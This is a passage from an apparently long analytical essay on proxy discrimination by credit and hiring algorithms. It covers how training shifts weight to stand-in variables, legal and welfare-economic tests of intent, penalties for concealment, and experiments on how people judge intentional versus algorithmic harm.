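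Fagan imagines a variable that raises annual profit by $100 per employee but leaves the workforce badly unbalanced between men and women. Intuitively, the employer should drop the variable, but he points out that any sacrifice of profit, however small, amounts to giving the employer a new goal. He hopes that courts will come to treat very small differences as practically equivalent, or that a cap on proxy power will deal with them.

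Fagan's main defence is a division of labour. In his view, deciding whether a goal is legitimate is a moral judgment that judges can make without technical help, while finding the best way to reach it is a technical question. Finding a better rule also requires a measurable goal. A law school that wants 90 percent of its students to pass the bar exam can compare two admissions algorithms, but Harvard cannot tell which algorithm better serves its stated aim of training future leaders. When an employer states no goal, Fagan would let the plaintiffs propose a plausible one, such as profit or lower staff turnover. If the judge finds it reasonable, the employer would then have to say what its real goals are and how much each matters.

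The welfare argument makes goals clearer without changing who picks them. Kasy and Abebe argue that who chooses an algorithm's objective is really a question of who owns and controls the data and the algorithms. Rambachan and colleagues admit that there may be no agreed goal to rely on, since a healthcare provider may want to predict what patients will cost when the public cares about how ill they are.

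Kasy mentions a compromise of taking a weighted average of the decision maker's profits and the wellbeing of the people it makes decisions about. If every dollar counts equally, this gives the same answer as Kaplow and Shavell, and the bank should switch to rule B if the search costs less than $350,000. A law that lets the bank keep rule A to keep its last $10,000, even when rule B is free to find, gives the bank's dollars at least 36 times the weight of its customers' dollars.

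## Whether an algorithm's use of a proxy can be intentional

The welfare formula has no term for motive, but American courts and many of the philosophers consider it. When a loan officer picks a variable, a court can ask the officer why. At the unaware lender, software picked the variables from several hundred, so it isn't obvious whose motive a court should examine.

### How training finds a stand-in

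What people call "the algorithm" is usually two programs, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. The screener takes an applicant's details and returns a prediction, such as the chance of default. The trainer builds the screener from records of past cases. People decide which cases go into the records, which outcome the screener should predict (the target), and which variables the trainer may consider. The trainer then sets the weight on each variable to fit the data. For example, if left-handed police officers in the records did the job as well as right-handed ones, the trainer gives handedness no weight, whatever the designers believe about it.

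Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers who match the applicants in the lending example, so 20 percent of the 200 divorced borrowers and 5 percent of the others defaulted. A single flag combines the name change and the joint accounts, and it marks 100 people, 80 of them divorced. As before, the flag doesn't help predict default once marital status is known. Training with marital status as an input will therefore give marital status a weight of 15 percentage points and the flag a weight of zero.

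Now withhold marital status. Of the 100 flagged borrowers, 17 defaulted, and of the 900 others, 63 did, which is 7 percent. The flag now predicts a difference of 10 points, so the trainer gives it that weight:

weight on the flag = 15 points × (80% − 13.3%) = 10 points

The two percentages are the shares of divorced people among flagged and unflagged borrowers. Whenever a withheld trait predicts the target and a remaining variable is correlated with that trait, the model shifts weight to that variable, even if nobody has thought about divorce. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias.

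Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that proxy discrimination by AI is virtually inevitable when the law forbids the use of a predictive trait and no other available data can capture its predictive power more directly. Their definition covers only variables that a model uses because of their link to the trait. Suppose a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Although Black customers pay more, membership is probably not a proxy for race in their sense, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that included race.

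Whether better data would remove the need for a proxy depends on why the trait predicts the target. The gene for Huntington's disease causes the illness directly, so a trainer without the test result will always gain from a proxy such as visits to a support group's website. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women drive more carefully than young men. Insurers have found care hard to measure, but data from devices that record sudden braking could replace proxies for sex. An employer that needs tall staff but has no data on height might end up using viewing habits, because they reveal sex and sex correlates with height. Adding height data would remove the need for that proxy. Similarly, if divorced people default more because two households cost more to run than one, good data on household spending could replace a name change as a proxy for divorce.

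### Why removing listed variables fails

Some laws ban obvious proxies along with the trait. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars employers and health insurers from using family medical history and visits to a genetic counsellor, as well as genetic test results. Prince and Schwarcz argue that software will find less obvious stand-ins, such as a combination of a person's location, web browsing and shopping.

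For example, suppose the law bars the bank from using either name changes or joint accounts, and the trainer instead uses a flag for a recent change of address, which applies to 100 borrowers, 60 of them divorced. The flag gets a weight of 15 × (60% − 15.6%), or about 6.7 points. The ban has made the bank's predictions somewhat less accurate and has reduced the effect on divorced people without ending it. Several weak variables together could restore most of what the ban removed.

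Banning a list of proxies still works best against people who intend to discriminate. If a head of credit knows of two good proxies for divorce and both are banned, that person has to give up or guess at others. Such bans work least well against software, which has no intentions.

Prince and Schwarcz consider a list of permitted variables the most effective alternative. The Affordable Care Act, for example, lets health insurers set premiums using only the number of people covered, their area, their age and whether they smoke. Prince and Schwarcz admit that this works by making machine learning almost useless for setting premiums, and that insurers have responded by designing benefits and advertising to put off expensive customers.

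Their argument shows that weight will move but not how much, which depends on the data and the type of model. Tschantz gives the example of a proxy that is the product of two variables. A trainer that can only add variables together will have difficulty reproducing it.

### The three lenders under each definition

Tschantz compares definitions of proxy discrimination based on statistical dependence, causal effects and intentions. The table applies these definitions to the hostile, knowing and unaware lenders. The last row uses the standard that Prince and Schwarcz adopt for discrimination by software. It counts awareness as well as purpose.

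| Question the definition asks | Hostile | Knowing | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the variable track divorce? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does changing the variable change decisions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does using it produce the disparity? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the lender use it because it tracks divorce? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did anyone mean to exclude divorced people? | Yes | No | No |
| Did anyone mean to, or know and carry on? | Yes | Yes | No |

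The result of the statistical test depends on which population is tested. Tschantz imagines a link that is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta, and asks which population should count for a hiring tool used mostly in Atlanta. This problem affects all three lenders equally.

The causal tests are harder to apply than the table suggests. Suppose a model counts a name change against applicants but counts a newly issued passport in their favour by the same amount, and everyone who changes their name gets a new passport. If an analyst changes only the name variable, the prediction changes. If the analyst also lets the passport variable change, as it would in practice, the effects cancel and the bank seems not to use the name change.

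To find out whether a variable produces the disparity, an analyst can delete it from the finished model or retrain the model without it. If the unaware lender's model were retrained without the name change, it would rely more on the change of address, so the name change would seem to be responsible for only part of the disparity. At a hostile lender that chose two variables by hand, the model would have no substitute for the name change, which would seem to matter more. The difference comes from the amount of data each lender uses, not from malice.

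Tschantz also suggests a test of whether a trainer uses a variable because it tracks the trait. The auditor supplies some datasets with a link between the two and some without it, and sees whether the variable drops out when the link is missing. It would at the unaware lender. But if the hostile head of credit wrote the rule by hand, the variable would stay whatever the data contained, and an auditor might conclude that its link with divorce had no influence. Tschantz acknowledges that the test can miss a decision maker who chose a method in order to exploit the link.

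A simpler check, which the statistician made in Fagan's example, is to add the protected trait and see whether the variable loses its weight. The check becomes unreliable when the proxy matches the trait exactly. Ridge regression, a common technique that spreads weight over related variables, would give each of them half, and another technique, the lasso, might give all the weight to either one. Fagan proposes strict liability for these near-perfect substitutes.

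Intention can also exist with little or no effect. A head of credit who refuses renters in the mistaken belief that most of them are divorced intends to exclude divorced people but may exclude hardly any. The lender then passes the statistical and causal tests and fails only the test of intention.

### Where the intention could be

A designer can train a model with the intent to discriminate. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm that deliberately hires its least productive minority applicants, then trains a model on their records so that it predicts poor performance for other minority applicants. A designer could also train the model badly in a way that hurts one group, but an outsider with the same data and target could expose that by building a much more accurate model.

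The hostile lender needs none of these tricks, because divorce predicts default in its records and ordinary training produces the model the head of credit wanted. An outsider who repeated the training would get a model that refuses the same 100 people. The evidence of intent would be in emails and meetings, as it was before lenders used software.

Intention might instead depend on what a company knows when it deploys a model. Prince and Schwarcz assume, in line with what they take to be the prevailing view, that discrimination by software is intentional only if a person builds in an unlawful objective or method, or at least knows that the software is discriminating and continues to use it. They don't defend this assumption at length. Unlike the Supreme Court's formula, their standard covers a lender that knowingly keeps using a discriminatory model. If a bank bought its model from a vendor,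 the two companies may know different things, and courts have begun to decide when a vendor is liable.

Under a standard based on knowledge, using the same model can become intentional discrimination once somebody tests it. Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, in a passage that Tschantz quotes, considered a school that doesn't know why its admissions formula works. They thought the school was innocent while it was ignorant, but that continuing to use the formula after learning the reason would be morally almost the same as having adopted it knowingly. They were uncomfortable with a rule that rewards ignorance. In a mock judicial opinion set in the world of the film *Zootopia*, the legal scholars James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich argued that if liability depended on knowing how a model works, employers would avoid finding out. The two scholars would require an employer whose model produces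 a disparity to show that the model's scores explain job performance and don't merely correlate with it.

The choice of target is a third possibility. A person makes that choice, and there is always a record of it because the training algorithm cannot run without a target. A police department that trains its hiring algorithm to predict arrests will hire different officers from one that trains it to predict rapport with the community. Kleinberg and colleagues also describe a data-entry firm that measures output by hours at work instead of by the amount of data entered. Women may work fewer hours because of differences in home life, so a manager who wanted fewer women could choose that target and call it neutral.

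A model trained to predict past decisions can reproduce the effects of the intentions behind them. If a bank trains its software to predict which applicants its loan officers approved in the past, and those officers disliked divorced people, the software will reproduce their refusals even if nobody now at the bank shares the dislike. The officers' intentions are among the causes of today's refusals, but a court looking for a current discriminatory purpose would find none.

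Tschantz notes that philosophers and computer scientists have developed ways of ascribing intentions to machines, and sees no philosophical bar to doing so. Prince and Schwarcz assume that software has no aims apart from those of its programmers or users, a view they say most commentators and courts share. Ordinary predictive models support this assumption because a retrained model, like the knowing lender, would stop using name changes if divorced people began to repay as reliably as everyone else. A training algorithm would aim to exclude divorced people for its own sake only if its objective rewarded that, and a person would have written that objective.

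European Union law avoids part of this problem. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), direct discrimination, the EU counterpart of disparate treatment, requires no intent. Using a criterion inextricably linked to a protected trait, as pregnancy is to sex, can be enough. EU courts also recognise discrimination through a decision maker's conscious or subconscious mental processes, but Weerts and colleagues find no clear test in the case law that would apply to a machine.

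### Whether software makes motives easier to inspect

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that, with the right rules, discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision. They start from evidence that people explain their own behavior badly. In one experiment, people about to use a photocopier let a stranger go first 60 percent of the time when the stranger gave no reason, 94 percent when the stranger said they were in a rush, and 93 percent when the stranger said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. In other experiments, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, but insisted that the others had made no difference. A hiring manager who sincerely denies that an applicant's sex mattered may therefore be wrong.

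An auditor can change one fact about an applicant and rerun the screening software to see whether the result changes, a question a manager could not answer about their own decision. "Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" argues that any discrimination in the screener must come from the outcome it is trained to predict, the variables it is given or the training procedure, including the choice of past cases. It attributes any remaining disparity to differences that existed before the bank or employer made any decision.

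They also expect lies about the target to be easier to expose. Suppose a firm trained its software to predict punctuality because it wanted to hire fewer women, and now claims to value punctuality most. Years of performance reviews and promotions will show whether that is true. Auditors can also compare the firm's target with others it could have used, its variables with those of competitors, and its training cases with its full applicant pool.

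These comparisons would reveal an odd target or doctored data, but they would reveal nothing wrong with the hostile lender's choices, because every lender wants to predict default, the variables improve the prediction, and the training cases are the bank's ordinary customers. An inspector would learn exactly what the bank chose but not why. The algorithm's advantage over a human process is that there are fewer choices to ask about, and the bank made them before any particular applicant applied.

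The argument also depends on firms keeping records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require firms to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and warn that discrimination could otherwise become harder to detect than it is now. Firms retrain the systems that place online adverts so often that it may be impossible to reconstruct the version that made a given decision.

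Even full records may not reveal a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz note that an insurer might not recognise one because its staff lack the expertise, because the model is too complex even for experts to follow, or because staff can see which variables matter but not why. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that nobody has to understand the code, because anyone with access can run it. But the most useful question for a court is whether a bank would have approved a divorced applicant if she were not divorced. An auditor cannot answer this by changing one input, because marital status is not an input. The auditor would have to change everything that goes with a divorce, such as her surname and address, and different auditors might change different things.

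Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, thinks this opacity matters less than it seems. Courts have long had to infer the purpose of policies that institutions devised and employees merely applied, and he regards software as a similar problem. He argues that discrimination law demands accountability, which doesn't require seeing inside the decision maker. That is a good reason not to excuse a bank because its model is obscure. It is less helpful to an applicant who must prove a purpose, since purpose is easier to infer from a policy that a committee debated than from one that a trainer selected from hundreds of variables.

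Another response is to look for unjustified disparities, regardless of intent. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical method for doing this. It would flag a hiring process that favours one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether people or software made the decisions.

### Reasons supplied afterwards

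The lesson of the photocopier experiment applies to people who build software as well as people who hire. Suppose the hostile lender trains twenty models, each with a sensible target, such as default within one year, default within three, or total profit per loan. It deploys the one that approves the fewest divorced applicants, then writes a memo explaining why that model's target is best. The memo may be persuasive, and the deployed model will match it. Only the other nineteen models would show that the lender chose the model first and found the reason afterward, so a law that required banks to keep records of only the deployed model would not preserve that evidence.

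An honest bank can produce the same kind of memo. When a regulator asks the unaware lender about the name change, an analyst might say that it indicates financial instability. That could be true, but nobody at the bank had a reason for using the variable. The training algorithm kept it because it reduced prediction error. If a court accepts the analyst's explanation as the bank's purpose, it will be judging a purpose that did not exist when the bank refused the loans.

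Large language models make such explanations easy to produce. A bank can enter an application and receive a decision with fluent reasons attached, but those reasons are further output from the model and may not describe the calculation that produced the decision. An auditor can check them in the way Kleinberg and colleagues suggest for any screener, by submitting the same application with and without a former surname. If the model approves one and refuses the other, and the stated reason for the refusal is low savings, that reason conceals the proxy. If the stated reason is the change of name, the bank has learned what the analyst told the knowing lender. Whether the next refusal is intentional then depends on what the bank does with that information and on which standard of intent the court applies.

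## How intent can change the social cost

Fagan's claim that proxy discrimination has the same social cost whether or not it is intended is partly factual and may be false. Unlike the three lenders in the example, real lenders with different motives may respond differently to bans and penalties, or hurt people in ways that a list of refusals doesn't record. Someone who cares only about wellbeing would then have a reason to ask about motive, because it could help them estimate H in the cost formula.

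### What the lender does next

Suppose a regulator bans the larger bank's rule A, which costs divorced applicants $600,000 a year. A hostile lender looks for another way to keep divorced people out, and has a 0.6 chance of finding a proxy that does as much harm. A careless lender, which never checked what its variables measured, has a 0.1 chance of stumbling on one. The expected further harm is:

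hostile lender: 0.6 × $600,000 = $360,000 a year

careless lender: 0.1 × $600,000 = $60,000 a year

The two banks had identical records before the ban, so those records could not have told the regulator which one to watch.

Suppose that monitoring a bank costs $150,000 a year and prevents all the harm from a new proxy. Monitoring is worth the money for the hostile bank but not for the careless one. The table shows the results for a regulator that supervises one of each.

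| Policy | Cost of monitoring | Expected harm prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor both banks | $300,000 | $420,000 | $120,000 |
| Monitor only the hostile bank | $150,000 | $360,000 | $210,000 |
| Monitor the bank that an investigation picks out as hostile, if it is wrong one time in five | $150,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |

Knowing for certain which bank is hostile is therefore worth up to $90,000 a year. An investigation that is wrong one time in five is worth only $30,000, and a trial about motive could easily cost more than that. If monitoring cost only $20,000 a bank, the regulator should monitor both, and knowing their motives would be worth nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues expect software to be easier to audit than people. If they are right, motive will lose much of its value as a predictor.

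Hylton (2010), in *Intent in Tort Law*, finds the same idea in Oliver Wendell Holmes's *The Common Law* (1881), which treated intent as a sign of how likely harm is. The law can punish attempted murder, although nobody has died, because someone who means to kill is likely to follow through. Similarly, the head of credit who refuses renters in the mistaken belief that most of them are divorced does divorced people little harm today, but will probably look for a better proxy after discovering the mistake.

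Motive can also predict how long a harmful rule will last. Suppose that after two years divorced borrowers start repaying as reliably as everyone else, and the careless bank drops the proxy while the hostile bank keeps it. Over five years, rule A would cost applicants $1.2 million at the careless bank and $3 million at the hostile one, even if the yearly loss were the same at both while the rule was in use.

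The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 are invented, however, and machine learning could easily change them. When a training algorithm loses one proxy, it shifts weight to others, regardless of anyone's intent. A careless bank with hundreds of variables might have a 0.9 chance of ending up with a new proxy, while a hostile manager who picks variables by hand can think of only so many. If the software's replacement did two-thirds as much harm as rule A, the expected harm would be 0.9 × $400,000, which is again $360,000. Motive would then not help predict the amount of harm, and the regulator should watch both banks equally. Motive predicts future harm better when people choose the variables than when software does.

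### Penalties and concealment

Economists who study tort law have also asked why courts are harder on deliberate wrongs. They start from the Hand formula, named after an American judge, which treats it as unreasonable to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. *An Economic Theory of Intentional Torts* (Posner and Landes, 1981) applies this formula to people who harm others on purpose. As Hylton explains the argument, the cost of the precaution is then negative, because leaving a neighbour alone takes less effort than attacking him. Since harm is also very likely, there is nothing to weigh, and the attacker should be liable without further inquiry.

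Dorsey Ellis objected that restraint does have a cost, because the wrongdoer gives up what they would have gained from the wrong. Someone who values a neighbour's property far more than its owner does might gain more by taking it than the owner would lose. The head of credit presumably gets some satisfaction from keeping divorced people out, but it would have to be worth $600,000 a year to outweigh the applicants' losses.

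In a 1987 book, Landes and Posner instead proposed inferring intent when harm is very probable or when avoiding it would be extremely easy. Under their theory, if someone drops bricks from a bridge onto a quiet road, a court should treat any injury as intended because not dropping them would have been so easy, even though the bricks would probably miss. Hylton thinks the theory is incomplete, because a starving man who steals bread is liable even though restraint would have meant severe hardship.

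The test suits lending better. A bank that already has the equally profitable rule B could avoid $360,000 of harm a year at almost no cost. If it keeps rule A, a court using this test would infer that it intended the harm, whether the reason was malice or inertia. The court may therefore treat the knowing lender like the hostile one. If rule B reduced the bank's profits by $500,000, the court would not infer intent, because avoiding the harm would cost more than the harm does.

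Applying such a test doesn't require reading the head of credit's mind. Holmes thought that intent meant knowing facts from which an ordinary person would foresee harm. On his view, someone who abandons a baby outdoors in the cold can be guilty of intending murder even if they hoped a passer-by would rescue it.

Deliberate wrongdoers also have a reason to hide what they do. A standard result in the economics of penalties is that the penalty should rise as the chance of detection falls:

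penalty = harm ÷ probability of detection

Suppose regulators catch a careless lender half the time, because its documents list the name-change variable openly, but catch a hostile lender only one time in five, because it disguises the variable. If each causes $600,000 of harm, the careless lender should pay $1.2 million when caught and the hostile one $3 million, so that each can expect to pay the full $600,000. If the penalty were $1.2 million for both, the hostile lender could expect to pay only $240,000 and might keep using the variable.

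This argument justifies a higher penalty for concealment rather than for malice. A careless bank that keeps no records, and so escapes detection four times in five, should also pay $3 million, while a hostile bank that advertised its policy and was certain to be caught should pay only $600,000. Concealment also adds costs, because the bank spends money disguising the variable and the regulator spends money finding it. A lawmaker could address these costs by penalising banks that destroy or falsify records, without asking why they wanted to avoid divorced customers.

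A better reason to reserve the heaviest penalties for intentional discrimination is that if any disparity could lead to a $3 million penalty, honest banks might stop lending to people with short credit histories, many of whom would have repaid. Honest banks have little to fear from a penalty that applies only to hostile lenders, as long as courts seldom confuse the two. Hylton explains some of the differences between torts in the same way. The law requires more proof of intent for assault, which includes threatening behaviour, than for battery, which involves physical contact, because threats are often mixed up with speech that the law doesn't want to discourage.

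Making lenders liable only for intentional discrimination rewards them for not checking their variables. One solution is to make every lender pay for the harm it causes and add a penalty for those that intended or hid it. The basic liability would give careless lenders a reason to check.

### Being singled out

A refusal may also hurt more if the applicant believes it was deliberate. Gray and Wegner (2008), in *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, tested this with physical pain. They gave 43 people electric shocks and asked them to rate the discomfort on a seven-point scale. Each participant thought that a partner in the next room, secretly working with the researchers, was choosing their tasks. In one group, the partner chose the shock. In the other, the partner chose a harmless listening task, but participants knew that the computer would give them the shock instead, without the partner's knowledge.

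Participants rated the intended shocks at 3.62 on average and the unintended ones at 3.00, although the researchers had set the voltage for each person in the same way and the groups' ratings had not differed significantly in practice rounds. People got used to the unintended shocks over time but not to the intended ones. The experiment was small, and the difference was only just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.03). Still, it measured the harm that the victims themselves experienced, which is the harm that belongs in the cost formula.

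The additional pain depended on what participants believed about their partner. A divorced applicant who never learns that the head of credit is hostile does not suffer it, while one who wrongly suspects the careless bank of hostility does. A welfarist should therefore attribute this cost to the belief rather than the motive, though the two will often occur together.

People who expect hostility may also stop applying. Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, using a simulated labour market with paid online participants. Some took a ten-question coding test and then chose repeatedly between applying for a job and taking a guaranteed payment. Others acted as recruiters and earned more if they hired people who had done well on the test. Recruiters who could see gender and age were less likely to hire women than other candidates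 with the same résumé. Women were more willing to apply when their résumés hid those details, while men applied at the same rate either way. Demand for hiding these details was strongest among candidates who had done best on the test, so the people an employer would most want to hire were the most sensitive to possible bias.

Boring and colleagues told every candidate, truthfully, that a particular recruiter would have turned them down. Women and older candidates cut back on later applications more when the recruiter had not seen their gender or age than when the recruiter had. A blind rejection is harder to blame on prejudice, so it is stronger evidence about the candidate's ability. The possibility of bias therefore discouraged people from applying initially but made rejection less discouraging.

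Both effects could occur in lending. Suppose news of the hostile bank's policy leads 100 creditworthy divorced people to give up on banks and borrow elsewhere, at a cost of $2,000 each. That adds $200,000 to the $600,000 that rule A already costs. Suppose also that 40 of the refused applicants conclude from the same news that they aren't bad risks after all, and get ordinary loans from other banks. That saves $80,000, so the net cost of the bank's known hostility is $120,000. With other numbers, the news could reduce the total cost.

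*Reducing perceptions of discrimination* (Ruebeck 2022) describes an experiment that comes close to reproducing the case of the three lenders, with the outcome fixed and only the explanation changed. Ruebeck planned to recruit 3,600 workers and assign most of them to the easier and worse-paid of two tasks. Managers who knew the workers' race and gender made the assignments for one group, managers who did not made them for another, and an algorithm that used only quiz scores and education made them for a third. All three methods evaluated every worker, so she could compare workers who would have been given the easier task under any of them and who differed only in what they believed about the decision.

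Boring and colleagues report that Ruebeck found that women who believed promotions were more discriminatory wanted higher pay to continue working, and that workers who perceived discrimination performed worse and were less engaged. These costs arise whenever workers suspect discrimination, even if they don't suspect malice. A worker might also reasonably suspect the algorithm of discriminating, since education can stand in for race.

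Customers also respond to how an algorithm discriminates. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, told 380 African American participants about a car insurer whose software had made a mistake in setting premiums. They varied whether the mistake hurt or helped Black customers and whether the software had used a proxy. When the mistake hurt Black customers, participants thought worse of the company if the software had used a proxy. In a similar experiment with 366 African Americans, a hospital's facial recognition system had failed Black doctors. Participants' willingness to recommend the hospital averaged 3.24 out of 7 if unrepresentative training data had caused the failure and 4.04 otherwise.

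Sarial-Abi and Giannetti did not find this additional hostility when software relied on factual information about the group, such as women taking more leave than men to look after relatives. They think people object most when an algorithm seems to sort them as a prejudiced person would, and that using statistics seems more objective. If that is right, a bank might lose more goodwill by using surnames to detect divorce than by openly using marital status, even if it refused the same people.

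The researchers also looked for this reaction among real customers, in 2,244 complaints involving software or algorithms that older Americans had sent to the CFPB. Complaints with words such as "bias" or "unfair" were more negative in tone. This is weak evidence, because "unfair" is itself a negative word and the complaints don't establish whether any algorithm had discriminated.

### Harm as other people judge it

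Juries and regulators have to estimate harm as outsiders, and intent can distort their estimates. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske asked people to assess identical losses with different causes. Eighty participants read about a chief executive whose bad investment had cut employees' pay. Some read that the investment was a mistake, others that the executive had made it on purpose so that employees would work harder. Those who thought it was deliberate rated the harm 39 percent higher, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

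In another experiment, 55 people read about a town that had run short of water, then watched a list of the resulting losses flash past and estimated the total, which was actually $2,862. People who thought a man had diverted the river on purpose guessed $5,120 on average, while the comparison group guessed $2,753. Scientific American reports that the comparison group thought he had diverted the river by accident, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that they blamed a drought. If they did, part of the gap might be due to human involvement rather than intent.

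Participants still overestimated the harm when Ames and Fiske paid them to be accurate, and when they were asked for a separate figure for punitive damages, so they were not just using the total to express disapproval. The effect depended on how much participants wanted to blame someone, and Ames and Fiske suggest that people exaggerate harm to build a case against the culprit.

A regulator that made proportionally the same errors about the larger bank would estimate the $600,000 loss at about $1.07 million if the lender was hostile and $577,000 if it was careless. It would then be willing to spend nearly twice as much to prevent the same refusals by the hostile lender. Fiske and Ames worry about this misallocation on a larger scale, since money a government spends on preventing deliberate harms such as terrorism cannot go to malnutrition or global warming.

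Legal training doesn't seem to stop people from rating intentional harms as more severe than equivalent accidental ones. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and people without legal training rated harms on a nine-point scale. The researchers matched the range of harms in the accidental and intentional cases, but all three groups rated the intentional ones as more severe. Judges and attorneys rated accidental harms lower than the untrained group did and intentional harms about the same, so the gap was wider among the professionals. The professionals' lower ratings for accidents may have been more accurate, but that would not explain why they rated equivalent harms differently.

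The same pattern appears in judgments of harm between racial groups. In an experiment in *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, participants rated the harm at 4.49 when the person responsible had bad intentions, 2.99 when the intentions were unknown and 2.32 when they were good. Black participants saw more harm overall than white participants (3.76 versus 2.79 on average).

People may even perceive suffering where there cannot be any. Other researchers told participants about a nurse who cut off the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Scientific American reports that participants thought the patient had greater mental capacities if the nurse did it on purpose than if it was an accident.

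Gonzalez, Jung and Critcher (2021), in *Responsibility Amplifies Empathic Forecasts*, found a similar tendency outside moral wrongdoing. Participants predicted how someone else would react to a pleasant or an unpleasant slideshow, and they expected a stronger reaction if they had chosen the slideshow themselves than if a computer had picked it at random. A further experiment indicated that this happens when a person both causes an outcome and intends it. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that people make this mistake because intended acts often do affect others more strongly, and people apply the same rule even when the other person cannot know what was intended.

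That may explain why the hostile lender's refusals can seem more harmful than the careless lender's even when applicants receive identical letters. Gray and Wegner's participants knew what their partner had chosen, but a divorced applicant who receives a form letter doesn't know the lender's intent. An observer who imagines that the hostile lender's refusal hurts the applicant more is therefore probably mistaken.

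### Outrage at people and at software

If people judge harm partly by motive, they may be more forgiving of software. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) asked participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm gave women lower ratings. On a 100-point scale, participants' outrage averaged 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. They also rated the algorithm as less motivated by prejudice (59 against 75), and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage.

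The effect is fairly consistent but not large. The first 240 participants showed no significant difference in outrage, so the researchers registered a plan to expand the sample, which reached 770 in the final analysis. Five further experiments on race, age and gender found effects ranging from 0.26 standard deviations in the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, to 0.80 in a sample of only 122. Among 155 Norwegian technology workers the effect was 0.34, and those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between human and algorithm.

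Companies may not benefit much from this leniency. In an experiment that measured outrage at the company itself, participants disapproved of its using an algorithm to screen applicants even before they heard of any discrimination. When they did hear of it, their outrage rose less than it did for a company that used a human, but it ended at about the same level, 64.5 compared with 60 for the company that used a human. When participants compared two companies side by side, they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly, and participants in a later experiment were less likely to hold such a company legally liable. People also responded to signs of a human motive behind the software, and were more outraged by an algorithm if the people who wrote it were men at a company known for sexism.

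In other experiments, people also tended to judge humans more harshly than machines when someone was treated unfairly, but machines more harshly than humans when someone got hurt. Differences in the intentions people attributed to humans and machines explained most of the gap for unfairness but not the gap for injuries.

The evidence is mixed. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies with 1,252 participants, who saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than humans who committed the same discriminatory act. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between laboratories does not fully explain the conflict. Participants in the larger set of experiments may have thought of an algorithm as a neutral calculator, while those in the other may have thought of it as the product of a sexist industry. The same refusals would then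 provoke more or less resentment depending on what the public believed about software.

### Whether resentment is a cost

Kaplow and Shavell treat satisfying a taste for fairness as part of wellbeing, like satisfying any other taste. Suppose a million people read about both lenders, and each would pay $1 to stop the hostile lender but nothing to stop the careless one. Their resentment would raise the social cost of the hostile lender's policy from $600,000 to $1.6 million, while the careless lender's would still cost $600,000. Intent would then matter a great deal even to a welfarist with no independent principle against malice.

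For Kaplow and Shavell, the strength of such a taste is an empirical question, and lawmakers should not substitute their own view of how much people ought to care. If the public stopped caring, the taste would count for nothing. Anyone who thinks that Helen, the secretly racist admissions officer, wronged her applicants will think this account mistakenly bases the objection to her conduct on the feelings of spectators.

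The $1 million figure is suspect even on welfarist terms. Ames and Fiske's results suggest that some people would pay their dollar because they overestimate what the refused applicants lost. Part of their concern is for those applicants, whose losses the formula already includes, so adding the full $1 million could count the same harm twice. A more careful survey would first tell people the true losses, then ask how much more they would pay because the refusals were deliberate.

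Counting resentment also means that a bank could reduce the measured social cost of its discrimination by letting software make the refusals, or by keeping its motives secret, even though the same people would still be without loans. If willingness to pay fell in proportion to the outrage ratings that Bigman and colleagues found, moving the decisions from a person to an algorithm would remove about a sixth of the resentment.

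The most serious difficulty with counting everyone's tastes is that hostile tastes count too. Suppose 10,000 of the bank's customers would each pay $100 to belong to a bank without divorced customers. Their $1 million would cancel out the resentment of the million newspaper readers. Without those readers, it would exceed the $600,000 that the refused applicants lose, and the refusals would be a net benefit under the formula. This is Ellis's objection applied to a large group instead of a single wrongdoer.

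A welfarist could reply that laws influence tastes, and that a government that gave in to hostile customers would soon have more of them. That may be true, but it makes the answer depend on a prediction about public opinion. The welfarist could instead exclude the hostile customers' taste because it is malicious, but the calculation would then depend on a moral judgment about motives, which it was supposed to avoid.

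It would be more consistent to leave out everyone's preferences about how other people should be treated. The newspaper readers' resentment and the customers' hostility would no longer count, but the applicants' own losses would, including the pain of knowing that someone had singled them out and the loans they never applied for. Motive would still help to predict harm and set penalties. Kaplow and Shavell could not accept this exclusion without narrowing their definition of wellbeing.

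The actions that resentment prompts may matter more than the feeling itself. Outrage leads people to boycott companies and demand punishment, and the threat of a boycott gives a bank a reason to check its lending rules. If the public is less angry about a biased model than about a biased manager, that pressure will be weaker when software makes the decisions. A regulator interested only in outcomes would then have a reason to impose heavier penalties on the bank that uses a model, even though its customers resent it less.

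## Measured disparities from algorithms without proven intent

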